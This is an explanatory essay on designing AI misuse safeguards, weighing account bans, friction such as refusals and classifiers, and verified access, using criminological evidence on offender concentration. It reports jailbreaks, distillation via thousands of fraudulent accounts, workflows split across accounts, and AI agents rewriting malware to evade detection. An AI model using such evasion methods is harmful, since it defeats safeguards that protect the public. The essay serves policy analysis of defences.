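# Designing AI misuse safeguards when a few people do most of the harm

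## The policy question and the ideas it rests on

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, which excludes accidents and incompetence. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines it in roughly this way. Fraud, malware, fake sexual images of real people and the design of toxins all count. AI companies try to prevent misuse with safeguards, which range from training a model to refuse certain requests to reporting a user to the police. Nearly all of these safeguards also hinder people who mean no harm.

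In most populations criminologists have studied, a small share of people commits a large share of the offences. If AI misuse follows the same pattern, a developer could focus on finding and removing the few dangerous users. It could instead make dangerous uses harder for everyone, or ask people to prove who they are before they get the most dangerous capabilities. The policy question is which of these deserves the most effort, and who should bear the inconvenience.

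### One banned account

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, flagged an account, and human reviewers examined it. OpenAI's vice president of global policy told the Canadian government in a letter that the company had banned the account but not told the police, because its staff saw no sign of the credible and imminent planning that its rules then required for a referral (O'Leary, 2026). Police allege that the account's holder killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). After the suspect's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the same person had used a second account.

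People still dispute why nobody called the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on suits alleging that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to call them. OpenAI denies the allegation.

The reviewers had to apply a rule that would work across the hundreds of millions of users O'Leary's letter mentions, so the right decision was less obvious then than it looks in hindsight. A looser rule would refer more dangerous people to the police, but also more novelists and more people in distress who would never hurt anyone. OpenAI has since loosened its rule, and O'Leary wrote that it would refer the same account today. OpenAI could also have refused to discuss violence with anybody, including historians and crime writers. An identity check at sign-up might have tied the second account to the first, but it would have meant asking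 a large part of the world's population for documents. Each of these measures would have inconvenienced a different set of people, and it is not clear that any of them would have prevented the killings.

### Requests, accounts and people

A safeguard can act on a request (one message to the model), an account (the login or paid connection through which requests arrive) or a person. Society cares about the misuser, the person or group that uses an AI system to harm others, but a developer mostly sees requests and accounts.

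One misuser can hold many accounts, so a count of bans can overstate the number of offenders. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three rival AI laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy abilities from Claude, Anthropic's model, by collecting its answers as training material. A single reseller of access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

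That reseller also mixed in requests from unrelated customers, so its accounts served many people. The same happens innocently when a company builds a product on another company's model and sends all its customers' requests through one account. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for such companies, warns that the whole organisation can lose access over suspicious activity if it has not given each end user a separate identifier. With identifiers, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned. Even then, a blocked user can return if the customer's sign-up process lets them open a new account, which OpenAI's *Safety checks* asks customers to prevent.

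Requests are an unreliable guide to intent as well. One prompt in the copying campaigns asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst. It would look innocuous on its own, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) makes the same point about violence, noting that a message can look harmless alone but worrying as part of a long pattern. Legitimate requests can also look malicious. A request to break into a server may come from a professional whom the server's owner has hired to test it. Such dual-use work, which can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, is common in security and biology.

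### The main kinds of safeguard

The developer trains the model itself to refuse certain requests, whoever sends them. Some users get past this with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that defeats its safeguards. Resistance to jailbreaks varies a good deal between models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests on hacking, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

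Classifiers are separate automated systems that label a request, answer or account as harmful or harmless. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which one classifier screens every request before the model receives it, and another checks the request and the answer together. The developer has to decide where to set the threshold for blocking. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless security requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this band the safety margin, and the people affected are mostly defenders doing ordinary work. Friction is the extra effort, delay, cost or refusal that falls on everyone who attempts a given use.

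Monitoring after the fact means reviewing conversations that have already taken place. Because the review does not have to happen in real time, it can compare messages across weeks and involve human reviewers, but it cannot take back an answer that the user already has.

Account-level enforcement means monitoring, restricting or removing particular accounts because of what they have done. Bans are the best-known form. Clymer and colleagues describe an escalating process in which an account is temporarily suspended, then warned, then banned, and a human reviewer reports the worst cases to the authorities. Anthropic gave itself the milder option of blocking accounts that show signs of misuse from using one tool, which lets Claude operate a computer.

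Identity checks, which banks call "know your customer", tie an account to a person. They can make bans harder to evade, since a banned user will struggle to open another account under the same name. They can also be used for verified access, which means fewer restrictions for users who have proved their identity and their legitimate need. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program of this sort for security professionals, with three tiers of access.

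### Stopping harm after the misuser has the capability

All of these safeguards are the developer's, and most of them try to keep a capability from people who would misuse it, but there are other places to intervene. In a paper written at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, Anderljung and Hazell divide the path from misuse to harm, which they call the Misuse Chain, into three stages.

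A misuser first needs capabilities, from AI and from elsewhere. The misuse then has to reach its victims, and afterwards both victim and misuser face the consequences. Safeguards can act at each of these stages. If someone uses a model to write personalised scam emails, the developer can act at the capability stage by blocking the requests or closing the account. At the harm stage, an email provider can filter the messages, whichever model produced them. At the response stage, a bank can refund the victim and a court can punish the sender, which may deter others. Capabilities include non-AI ingredients, so a chemical supplier that screens its orders can stop a poisoner whom the model's developer missed.

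Later interventions are usually better aimed, because by then people know more about what the user did. An email filter can check the actual scam, while the model's developer sees only a request for a friendly message about an invoice. Blunt early rules can block whole classes of legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* gives the example of a ban on all text about violence, which would also stop a model from analysing fiction. The paper still favours restricting capabilities where the harm is very large and later measures work badly. A chemical attack is one example, since its harm can't be reversed afterwards the way a scam victim's money can be refunded.

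They call the underlying problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and offer a ratio that, in effect, divides the harm an intervention prevents by the legitimate value it destroys. Suppose a filter stops 80 misuses and wrongly blocks 10,000 legitimate requests, each worth $1 to the user. If each misuse would have cost a victim $10,000, the filter prevents $800,000 of harm for $10,000 of lost value, a ratio of 80. If each would have cost $50, the ratio falls to 0.4, and the filter does more harm than good even though its accuracy hasn't changed. The ratio is only as reliable as the estimates behind it, which are very rough for rare catastrophes.

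### How to read a concentration curve

Concentration is the degree to which a small share of people accounts for a large share of offences or harm. You can draw it as a curve by ranking people from most to least active and adding up their offences in that order. Here are ten invented people who commit 20 offences between them.

| Person | Offences | Running share of all ten people | Running share of the five offenders | Running share of offences | Damage done |
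|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 10% | 20% | 60% | $1,200 |
| B | 4 | 20% | 40% | 80% | $400 |
| C | 2 | 30% | 60% | 90% | $200 |
| D | 1 | 40% | 80% | 95% | $50,000 |
| E | 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | $100 |
| F to J | 0 | 100% | n/a | 100% | $0 |

The horizontal axis of the graph shows the running share of people, and the vertical axis shows the running share of offences. If all ten people had offended equally, the points would lie on a straight diagonal. Here the line rises to 60% at the first person, reaches 80% at the second and then flattens. A line that bows further towards the top left corner means that offences are more concentrated among a few people.

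How concentrated offending looks depends heavily on who is included on the horizontal axis. Among all ten people, the most active 20% commit 80% of the offences. Among the five offenders, the most active 20% is A alone, who commits 60%. The offences are the same in both cases, and the concentration looks stronger in the first only because it includes five people who committed no offences.

This effect is enormous for AI services. Suppose a service has 100 million users and 1,000 of them misuse it once each. Then 0.001% of users account for all the misuse, which sounds extremely concentrated even though every misuser is equally active. Removing 100 of them would prevent only a tenth of the misuse. If the 1,000 misusers followed a curve like the one for A to E, removing the worst 100 would prevent far more. Knowing that very few users cause the misuse therefore doesn't help much in predicting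 whether bans will work. Concentration among misusers is a more useful measure. It should count people rather than accounts, because one misuser with 20,000 accounts can make the same data look very concentrated or hardly concentrated at all, depending on which is counted.

### Counting offences and weighing harm

Person D committed only one of the 20 offences but did 96% of the damage, as the last column of the table shows. A policy that acts only after repeat offences would catch A early but miss D entirely.

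Risk analysts deal with this by estimating expected harm, the average harm to expect over many repetitions of the same situation. In its simplest form:

expected harm = number of actors × chance of success × severity

A thousand fraudsters who each have a 10% chance of taking $5,000 give an expected loss of $500,000. Two people who each have a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage give an expected loss of $20 million, forty times as much, though probably neither will succeed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) adds the number of attempts each actor makes in a year as a factor. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) repeats the multiplication for each route to harm and weights the routes by how the developer releases the model. Among safeguards, bans reduce the number of actors, friction reduces attempts and the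 chance of success, and measures late in the Misuse Chain reduce severity.

Rare actors matter most in biological attacks. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates a 0.15% chance per year that a lone attacker starts an epidemic. Because a single success could kill millions, that means about 2,000 expected deaths a year. If AI systems guided many more science graduates through the laboratory work and planning, and nobody added protections, Righetti's central estimate rises to 14,000, with a 90% range from about 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the model arrived at a median of 8,000. The exact figures are too uncertain to rely on, but even the low end is a lot of expected deaths from a kind of attacker who does not appear in most years.

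A safeguard can remove only the harm that the AI system adds through uplift, which is the help it gives a misuser beyond what other available tools would give. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a famous flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would provide no uplift because every scanner detects the flaw.

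### Four numbers for judging an alarm

Four terms help describe how well a classifier, or a human reviewer, picks out misuse. The base rate is the share of all requests, sessions or users that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, and it matters most to users whose accounts have been suspended.

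People easily confuse recall, precision, the false-positive rate and the base rate because each is a percentage of a different group. Anderljung and Hazell cite an early OpenAI classifier for spotting AI-written text, which had a recall of 26% and a false-positive rate of 9%. Its precision can't be calculated from those two figures alone, because it also depends on how much of the text was AI-written. By Bayes' rule, when the base rate is very low, most alarms can be false even if the false-positive rate is small. All four numbers also depend on whether the unit being judged is a request or an account. A classifier that is poor at judging single requests may be quite good at judging accounts once it has a few hundred requests from each.

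### Three positions

Some people want developers to act against the few by finding the most dangerous misusers, closing their accounts and leaving other users mostly alone. Others want to make misuse harder for everyone through refusals, classifiers and other friction. This is a form of what criminologists call situational prevention, which means changing the setting so that an offence is harder, riskier or less rewarding. A third group wants developers to verify people's identity and need before giving them access to the most dangerous capabilities, and to place fewer restrictions on those who pass.

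In practice, developers mix the three approaches. For Astra, OpenAI refuses a broader range of security requests from accounts it considers higher risk. It also accepted more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and it limited advanced security work to a small group of testers before extending it through Daybreak Blue, an access programme that requires approval. The argument is over which approach to rely on most, and much of it depends on how few misusers there are, whether anyone can recognise them in time, and whether those who are blocked give up or go elsewhere.

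## The case for acting against the few

If a few people do most of the harm, stopping them prevents most of it, and everyone else can carry on as before. A novelist who asks about poisons and an engineer who asks how attackers break into a server would both get answers, because neither has hurt anybody. Refusals and filters burden all users, while a ban burdens the person who misbehaved, at least when the developer has identified the right person.

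Acting against people also lets a developer judge weeks of conduct instead of a few lines of text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, describes how a user can combine individually permissible steps across several sessions and accounts into a harmful workflow. A reviewer could notice this only by looking at the whole operation.

Bans could help stop even a person who needs to succeed only once, such as a would-be poisoner. OpenAI expects that someone attempting a biological or chemical attack would need repeated, tailored help with problems at many steps, so it worries less about a single bad answer slipping through. If that is right, even a one-time attacker would have many conversations with the model before the attack, and the developer would have time to act on them.

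All of this depends on the few really doing most of the harm. The best evidence on that comes from ordinary crime.

### How concentrated crime is

In the best-known study, Marvin Wolfgang and colleagues examined the juvenile police records of all the boys born in Philadelphia in 1945 who still lived there ten years later. The cohort included boys who never got into trouble, so the researchers could measure offending across a whole population and not just among people already in custody. They reported in 1972 that boys with at least five police contacts, whom they called chronic offenders, made up 6% of the cohort and had about 52% of the contacts.

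People usually quote the chronic offenders' share of all the boys, which was 6%. But only about a third of the boys had any police contact, and the chronic offenders made up 18% of these delinquents. Nearly a fifth of the delinquents had half of the contacts, which is much less startling.

In 2017 a team of criminologists published the first systematic review of studies measuring how crime is distributed across people. They found 73 studies and based their estimates on the 30 that reported enough of the distribution to fit a curve. They fitted one curve to studies of whole populations and another to studies of offenders only. The most active 10% of people accounted for about 66% of crime, while the most active 10% of offenders accounted for about 41%. The figure for offenders stayed between 37% and 43% when the team looked separately at men and women, at young people and adults, and at the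 United States and other countries.

According to the review, the most active 20% of offenders commit about 58% of crimes. The popular figure of 80% is about right for the most active 20% of all people, offenders or not.

Any plan that starts from known offenders has to use the lower figures. Imagine a police force that wants to stop the people behind 66% of its city's crime. It can't use "the most active 10% of residents" as a target list, because most residents have no offences to rank. It has to work through the offenders, and the top fifth of those gets it only to 58%. So it would have to stop more than one offender in five, which is a lot of people. (The two curves come from different sets of studies, so the comparison is rough.)

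An AI developer is in the same position, since its investigators start from accounts that already show suspicious activity. If misusers resemble other offenders, removing the worst tenth would prevent at most about 41% of the misuse.

Most of the studies behind these curves counted arrests, police contacts or convictions, so they measure only the offending that the authorities noticed. The true concentration could be lower if police watch known troublemakers more closely than other people, or higher if the most prolific offenders are good at not getting caught.

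### Selective incapacitation

One proposed response to these findings was to lock up the busiest offenders for longer and the others for less time. Greenwood and Abrahamse (1982), in *Selective Incapacitation*, estimated what this might achieve. They used a survey by Rand, an American research organisation, of 2,100 men in the prisons and jails of California, Michigan and Texas about the crimes they had committed while free. Half of the active robbers reported fewer than five robberies a year, while a tenth reported more than 87. Half of the active burglars reported fewer than six burglaries a year, and a tenth more than 230.

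Incapacitation means preventing crimes by confining the person who would have committed them. Greenwood and Abrahamse used a simple model of it:

share of crime that remains = 1 / (1 + λqJS)

Here λ is the number of crimes an offender commits per year when free, q is the chance that a crime leads to arrest and conviction, J is the chance that a conviction leads to prison, and S is the average sentence in years. In their example, an offender commits ten crimes a year, q is 3%, J is 50% and S is two years. Then λqJS is 0.3, and the offender commits 1/1.3, or 77%, of the crimes they would have committed if never imprisoned, so prison prevents the other 23%.

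For an offender who commits 87 crimes a year and faces the same police and courts, λqJS rises to 2.61, and prison prevents 72% of the crimes. Each year in prison prevents 87 crimes by this offender, compared with ten by the first, so if prison places are scarce, they should go to the offender with the higher crime rate.

It is difficult to tell high-rate offenders from low-rate ones. Greenwood and Abrahamse built a scale from seven yes-or-no items, including a conviction before the age of 16, recent heroin or barbiturate use, and being out of work for most of the previous two years. They classed anyone with four or more "yes" answers as a predicted high-rate offender. In California, the predicted high-rate robbers reported about 31 robberies a year on average, against about two for the predicted low-rate robbers. Greenwood and Abrahamse estimated that longer terms for the predicted high-rate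 robbers and shorter terms for all the others would cut robberies in the state by 15%, with 5% fewer robbers in prison. California would have had to imprison 25% more robbers to get the same reduction by lengthening every robber's term equally.

In Texas the policy looked much worse. The state would have needed 30% more imprisoned robbers to cut robberies by 10%, because even its predicted high-rate robbers reported committing only about eight robberies a year. So targeting works well when the worst offenders are extremely active, not just more active than the rest.

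The idea quickly became popular with politicians. *The Rand Inmate Survey*, Christy Visher's 1986 reanalysis of the survey, describes bills that state legislators introduced in 1982 and 1983 to write selective incapacitation into sentencing law. Critics doubted that prisoners had told the truth about their crimes, and many thought it wrong to lengthen someone's sentence because of their employment record. The scale was also often wrong. Greenwood and Turner's *Selective Incapacitation Revisited* (1987) reported that it had put only 51% of the robbers and burglars in the right band, and that arrest records alone could not identify the high-rate offenders.

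They also found a possible reason why arrest records did so badly. By the prisoners' own reports, the predicted high-rate offenders ran a 1–2% risk of arrest for each crime, while the others ran 3–4%. Either the predicted high-rate offenders were better at avoiding arrest or they exaggerated how many crimes they had committed. If they were better at avoiding arrest, that should worry AI developers too, because the accounts that are easiest to catch may belong to clumsy misusers rather than prolific ones.

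The moral objection to bans is weaker than the objection to imprisonment, because a user whom a developer misjudges loses an account rather than several years of life. The benefit is weaker too, because a banned user can open another account the same afternoon or try another company's model, whereas a prisoner can't rob anybody outside the prison. Greenwood and Abrahamse assumed that nobody would take the place of an imprisoned robber, and they listed this among the assumptions that needed testing. A developer who relies on bans has to assume the same about banned users, and also that they will stay away.

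### Focused deterrence

Police have since found a way to focus on the few that is better supported by evidence and does not depend on long prison sentences. In a focused deterrence programme, police and their partners identify the groups or people behind a particular problem, often gang shootings. They tell those people directly that further violence will bring concentrated attention from police and prosecutors, and offer social services to anyone who wants to stop.

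*Focused deterrence can reduce crime* (Braga, Turchan and Weisburd, 2026) pooled 50 controlled evaluations of these programmes. Crime fell by 23% in the treated groups relative to the comparison groups. In the nine evaluations that assigned the programme at random, the reduction was 16%. The lower figure is more reliable, because without random assignment the treated places may have differed from the others in ways that would have lowered crime anyway. A 16% reduction is still substantial for a policy that leaves most residents alone.

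Programmes against gun violence by gangs and similar groups had the largest effects. There is less evidence on deterring lone offenders. An earlier review, *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* (Braga, Weisburd and Turchan, 2019), covered 24 evaluations, none of them randomised. Twelve dealt with gangs, nine with drug markets and only three with high-risk individuals. Groups may respond better because gang members can pass on the warning and put pressure on each other.

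Some AI misusers do belong to organised groups, such as scam companies and state hacking units. But a warning deters people only if they believe that whoever gives it can act on it. Police can arrest a gang member they have warned, whereas a developer can only close an account. Anything further depends on a police force being able and willing to reach a user who may live in another country under a false name. The trials are therefore good evidence that concentrating on the few can work, but rather weak evidence that account bans will.

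Braga and colleagues also report that many cities struggled to run the programmes as designed and to keep them going. Developers have an advantage because much of their monitoring is automatic, while a policing programme can depend on a police chief's continued interest.

### How much harm bans could avert

Some simple arithmetic shows what the crime figures would mean for bans. Suppose an AI service has 1,000 misusers, and the worst 100 of them do 41% of the harm. (This assumes that harm is as concentrated as offences.) The developer catches 60 of those 100, on average halfway through their activity. Nobody whom it bans comes back, and nobody takes their place. Then:

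harm averted = 41% × 60% × 50% ≈ 12%

That is far less than "most of it", because each step of the calculation lowers the headline figure. Even if the developer caught all 100 before they did any harm, it would avert only 41% of the total, because the other 900 misusers do the rest.

However, the developer had to deal with only 60 people to get that 12%. If it had picked 60 of the 1,000 misusers at random and banned them halfway through their activity, it would have averted 3%. Aiming at the worst tenth makes each investigation about four times as productive. This matters because skilled investigators are scarce and a complicated case can take a lot of their time.

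The result is sensitive to each assumption. The table shows the result under different assumptions, still supposing that nobody returns or is replaced.

| Harm done by the worst tenth | Share of them caught | Share of their activity over when caught | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 60% | 50% | 12% |
| 41% | 90% | 50% | 18% |
| 41% | 60% | 10% | 22% |
| 80% | 60% | 50% | 24% |

The developer catches no more people in the third row than in the first, but it catches them much sooner, which nearly doubles the benefit. Catching people early is hard. A boy in Philadelphia counted as a chronic offender only at his fifth police contact, so no policy aimed at chronic offenders could have prevented his first five contacts. A developer that waits for an equally clear pattern before banning anyone will also be late, but one that acts on the first suspicious conversation will make more mistakes.

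The last row is the most favourable to bans. A fraud company or an espionage unit may do hundreds of times as much damage as an ordinary misuser. If so, the worst tenth could account for far more than 41% of the harm, and investigating a single group would be worthwhile even if it took months.

### From a suspicious account to the people behind it

The large developers employ investigators for this purpose. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the company's own team, describes how the team looks for concerning activity, investigates what the user was doing, and identifies who is responsible if the evidence allows. The team bans the accounts involved, uses what it has learned to improve the company's classifiers and policies, and shares information with governments and other partners where relevant.

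An investigation can start from the developer's own detection tools or from an outside tip. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how a tip from Meta, the owner of Facebook, led OpenAI to an account, probably run from Russia, that was used to write articles and posts about African politics. Some of the posts appeared on Facebook pages that posed as local news outlets. Each company could act only on its own service, so OpenAI banned the account and Meta banned the pages.

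The next step is to find the other accounts in the same operation. In another of OpenAI's cases, people using a small set of accounts drafted emails inviting American officials and policy analysts to do paid consulting for a firm in Hong Kong. They wrote to ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese, which is standard in mainland China, while Hong Kong typically uses Traditional. They were mostly active during mainland business hours and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Each of these facts is true of many harmless people, but together with the fake corporate identity, they suggested a single operation trying to recruit the officials, possibly for a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI couldn't establish whether anyone had sent the emails.

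Investigators can also look for the model's output in public. OpenAI found that one user had generated batches of short comments that then appeared on X and Telegram under accounts that seemed to belong to people in different parts of the world.

If the developer removes a whole cluster of linked accounts at once, the operator can't simply switch to another account and has to at least start again. OpenAI did this to a romance scam that was probably run from Cambodia, banning a group of ChatGPT accounts and a customer who had connected OpenAI's models to an automated chatbot. The scam had a lead generation department and a reception team, and it probably defrauded hundreds of people a month.

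The scam shows why this approach appeals to people. Its staff mostly asked ChatGPT for translation, advertising copy and help with a website, and a rule strict enough to refuse those requests would have made ChatGPT useless for millions of ordinary businesses. OpenAI could stop the scammers without such a rule because it knew who they were. But the estimate of hundreds of victims a month suggests that they had done a lot of harm by the time OpenAI acted, though it rests mainly on what the scammers typed, which OpenAI could not verify.

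Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes actors who did damage on a larger scale. One group, which Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It also broke into a North African government's technology authority and took more than 300,000 national identity records. The report's cases show that a single group can do enough harm to justify a long investigation, but Anthropic chose them because they were notable and unusual, so they can't show how harm is distributed across all misusers.

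Anthropic also reports that lone individuals now run campaigns against many victims that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. If one person can do the work of a team, stopping that person prevents more harm, which strengthens the case for acting against the few. But if hacking no longer takes much skill, more people will be capable of it, and the harm may no longer come mostly from a few.

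Even a well-run investigation can trace misuse to an account whose holder did not commit it. In one case, a group of criminals stole the key that a company's software used to connect to its AI account. They used the key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Closing the account would have stopped them, but the account holder was one of their victims.

Anthropic publishes indicators of compromise from its investigations so that other organisations can also act against the attackers it bans. These indicators are technical traces of an attack, such as the web addresses that malware connects to. Other organisations can search their own systems for these traces and block the attacker there. This may be more useful than the ban itself, since it works whichever model the attacker uses next. However, the Russian group had built AI agents that checked whether security products recognised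 its tools and rewrote any recognised tool until it was no longer detected. Indicators that depend on recognising a particular piece of malware will go out of date faster as more attackers do the same.

### Restricting an account without closing it

A ban is a severe response to a suspicion, so developers tend to wait until they are fairly sure, and their bans come late. OpenAI's practice with GPT-6 Astra is partly a way to avoid this delay.

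When an account crosses a set level of risk in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, OpenAI may send it for a deeper automated review, and in some cases a human reviews it. Repeated attempts to chain software flaws together into a working attack can count against an account. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, remove its access to the most advanced capabilities, or invite the user to apply for an OpenAI access programme. In more serious cases, OpenAI suspends or bans the account.

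OpenAI trained Astra with two versions of its refusal boundary, the line between requests it will help with and requests it won't. Under the standard version, Astra helps with much dual-use security work, most of which it refuses under the stricter version. OpenAI switches accounts it assesses as higher risk to the stricter version, and its monitoring now takes in more context for those users. Two people can therefore ask Astra the same question about a software flaw, and one will get an answer while the other is refused because of their earlier activity. There is a similar stricter boundary for biology.

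This lets OpenAI act earlier and with less certainty than a ban requires. In the earlier example, the developer bans 60 misusers halfway through their activity. If it put them under a stricter boundary a quarter of the way through, and this blocked half of the harm they would have done between then and the ban, it would avert another 41% × 60% × 25% × 50%, or about 3% of all harm. That would raise the total averted from 12% to about 15%. The gain is modest, but it would be larger if the stricter boundary also caught some of the 40 misusers whom the developer never becomes sure enough to ban.

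A wrongly flagged user also loses less. A student who was curious about malware can still use Astra for essays and ordinary programming. A professional who tests companies' defences loses more, because dual-use requests are most of the job. That person's work also looks more like an attacker's than almost anyone else's, so wrong flags are likely to fall on the people who most need the model's help with security. OpenAI concedes that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" where so much work is dual-use, and that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work. It has therefore expanded its trusted access programmes. A defender mistaken for an attacker can apply to one, and will have to prove who they are.

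## The case for making misuse harder for everyone

Account-level enforcement requires a developer to judge individual users, and the developer can judge wrongly or too late. Friction applies to everyone, so it doesn't depend on that judgement. If a model refuses to write ransomware for anybody, the developer doesn't need to know whether the person asking is a professional criminal, a bored student or someone who hasn't yet decided what to do with the answer.

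Making misuse harder for everyone also works on a first offence. A car lock works as well against someone who has never stolen anything as against a habitual thief. This matters most for people like D in the earlier table, who offend once and do nearly all the damage.

Friction also doesn't require a developer to keep records on users. A classifier can check a request and its answer without storing either, whereas a developer that judges weeks of conduct has to store weeks of conversations. In practice, developers want both kinds of protection. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic on models of that class for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. It later let eligible business customers use the model with no retention, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a system in which those customers store the data themselves.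 A product that refuses requests may therefore still keep records for other reasons.

### Changing the setting instead of the offender

Criminologists developed the theory of situational prevention from the 1970s onwards because welfare programmes, ordinary policing and rehabilitation all seemed to be failing to stop crime from rising. The textbook chapter *Situational measures and mechanisms* quotes the definition given by Ronald Clarke, the theory's main architect. He defines situational prevention as measures that target a very specific form of crime, change the immediate environment in a systematic and lasting way, and make the crime seem harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable to a wide range of offenders.

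A clothes shop that keeps losing whole racks of expensive jackets could try to find the gang responsible. It could also hang the jackets with the hooks facing alternate directions, so that nobody can lift off an armful at once. A thief can still take one jacket. Situational measures like this rarely make a crime impossible, but they succeed if enough people decide it is no longer worth the trouble.

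That reasoning comes from rational choice theory, in the weak form that Clarke and Derek Cornish gave it in 1986. They assumed only that people considering a crime take some account of effort, risk and reward, not that they calculate carefully. A small change will therefore deter those who were already close to deciding against it. Cornish later added that most crimes follow a script. A joyrider has to bring tools, get into a car park, loiter unnoticed, choose a car, break in and drive out, and the crime fails if the driver comes back or the gates close for the night. A cyberattack planned with an AI model also has a script, and a developer can stop it by blocking any step the attacker can't complete some other way.

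Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson's 1979 routine activity theory explains how opportunities for crime arise. A predatory crime needs a likely offender and a suitable target to meet where no capable guardian is present. Crime can therefore rise even if people are no more inclined to commit it. After the Second World War, Western homes held more portable valuables and more women took paid jobs, so burglars had more to steal and fewer people at home to stop them.

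Paul Ekblom and Nick Tilley argued in 2000 that an offender also needs the resources to commit the crime, such as a ladder or a weapon. This matters especially for AI misuse, because a capable model is a resource that could let someone with no skill act on bad intentions.

Felson and Clarke also doubted that people divide neatly into offenders and everyone else. They cited a 1928 study in which Hartshorne and May gave schoolchildren chances to cheat on tests, lie about it and steal, and few of the children resisted. If opportunity turns some people into offenders, investigators won't be able to identify some AI misusers in advance, because those people will have no plan to misuse anything until they find that it's easy.

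### The five families of technique

In 2003 Cornish and Clarke grouped 25 techniques of situational prevention into five families. The table gives an example of each family from ordinary crime and a rough counterpart in AI.

| Family | Example from crime | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Steering locks on cars | Refusals, and rate limits that cap how many requests an account can send |
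| Increase the risks | Burglar alarms, and visible identity cards for taxi drivers | Logging and later review, and payment checks that make it harder to stay anonymous |
| Reduce the rewards | Tags that spill ink on stolen clothes | Sending a risky request to a weaker model, whose answer is less useful to an attacker |
| Reduce provocations | Rapid repair of vandalism, which discourages imitation | Fixing a jailbreak before other people copy it |
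| Remove excuses | Roadside signs that show drivers their speed | A warning, at the moment of the request, that the use breaks the rules |

The College of Policing's *What is situational crime prevention?* (2022) observes that measures against neighbourhood crime mostly increase the effort or risk for offenders, and the same is true of AI safeguards. Other kinds of measures, such as warnings, may deserve more attention. A warning won't stop a ransomware gang, but it might stop someone who is about to send a former partner a cruel message and hasn't thought of it as harassment.

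Logging increases the risk to a misuser only if somebody looks at the logs, and no company can employ enough people to read every conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper way to review them. After each of Claude's responses, Anthropic's system adds a short instruction for Claude to report whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. The check takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. Since June, Anthropic has used it to find large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed.

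Offenders' beliefs about the risk of getting caught can matter as much as the risk itself. In three villages in South Wales, a police campaign persuaded householders to mark their property, and burglary fell. Gloria Laycock, who studied the scheme, concluded that the publicity caused the drop. Local burglars believed that marking was effective, although their chance of getting caught had not risen. AI developers might similarly deter some people just by announcing that they review conversations. But the effect may not last if they only announce it. Car park cameras seem to lose their effect quickly when they only appear to raise the risk.

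### What happened when the means disappeared

By 2008, more than 200 studies had found that situational measures can prevent crime, according to *Situational measures and mechanisms*. The most famous evidence concerns suicide. British homes once used coal gas, which contained a lot of carbon monoxide. During the 1960s and early 1970s, suppliers gradually replaced it with non-toxic gas for reasons unrelated to suicide.

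Clarke and Mayhew (1988) traced what followed in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*. In 1963 there were 5,714 suicides in England and Wales, 40% of them (roughly 2,290) by domestic gas. By 1975 gas suicides had almost ceased and the total had fallen by 2,021, to 3,693. That fall was nearly as large as the number of gas suicides in 1963, even though suicide rose in most other European countries over the same years. Clarke and Mayhew argued that if removing an opportunity can prevent an act as serious as suicide, it should also prevent crimes, which people often commit for weaker reasons.

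The evidence from coal gas is more mixed than criminologists sometimes suggest. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that suicides by other methods had generally increased, markedly in some groups. In Scotland, the gas suicide rate fell by about 4 per 100,000 between 1962 and 1975, but the overall rate fell by less than 1, according to figures in the systematic review *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*. Increases in suicides by other methods appear to have offset most of the benefit there.

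One possible explanation is that unemployment was pushing suicide up. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, found that suicide by means other than gas closely followed unemployment between 1955 and 1980, and unemployment was rising while the gas became safer. If unemployment caused the extra deaths, the change in the gas supply saved more lives than the totals suggest, but it saved fewer if people switched methods. The Scottish figures strongly suggest that some people switched, but the fall in England and Wales is too large for switching to have cancelled the benefit.

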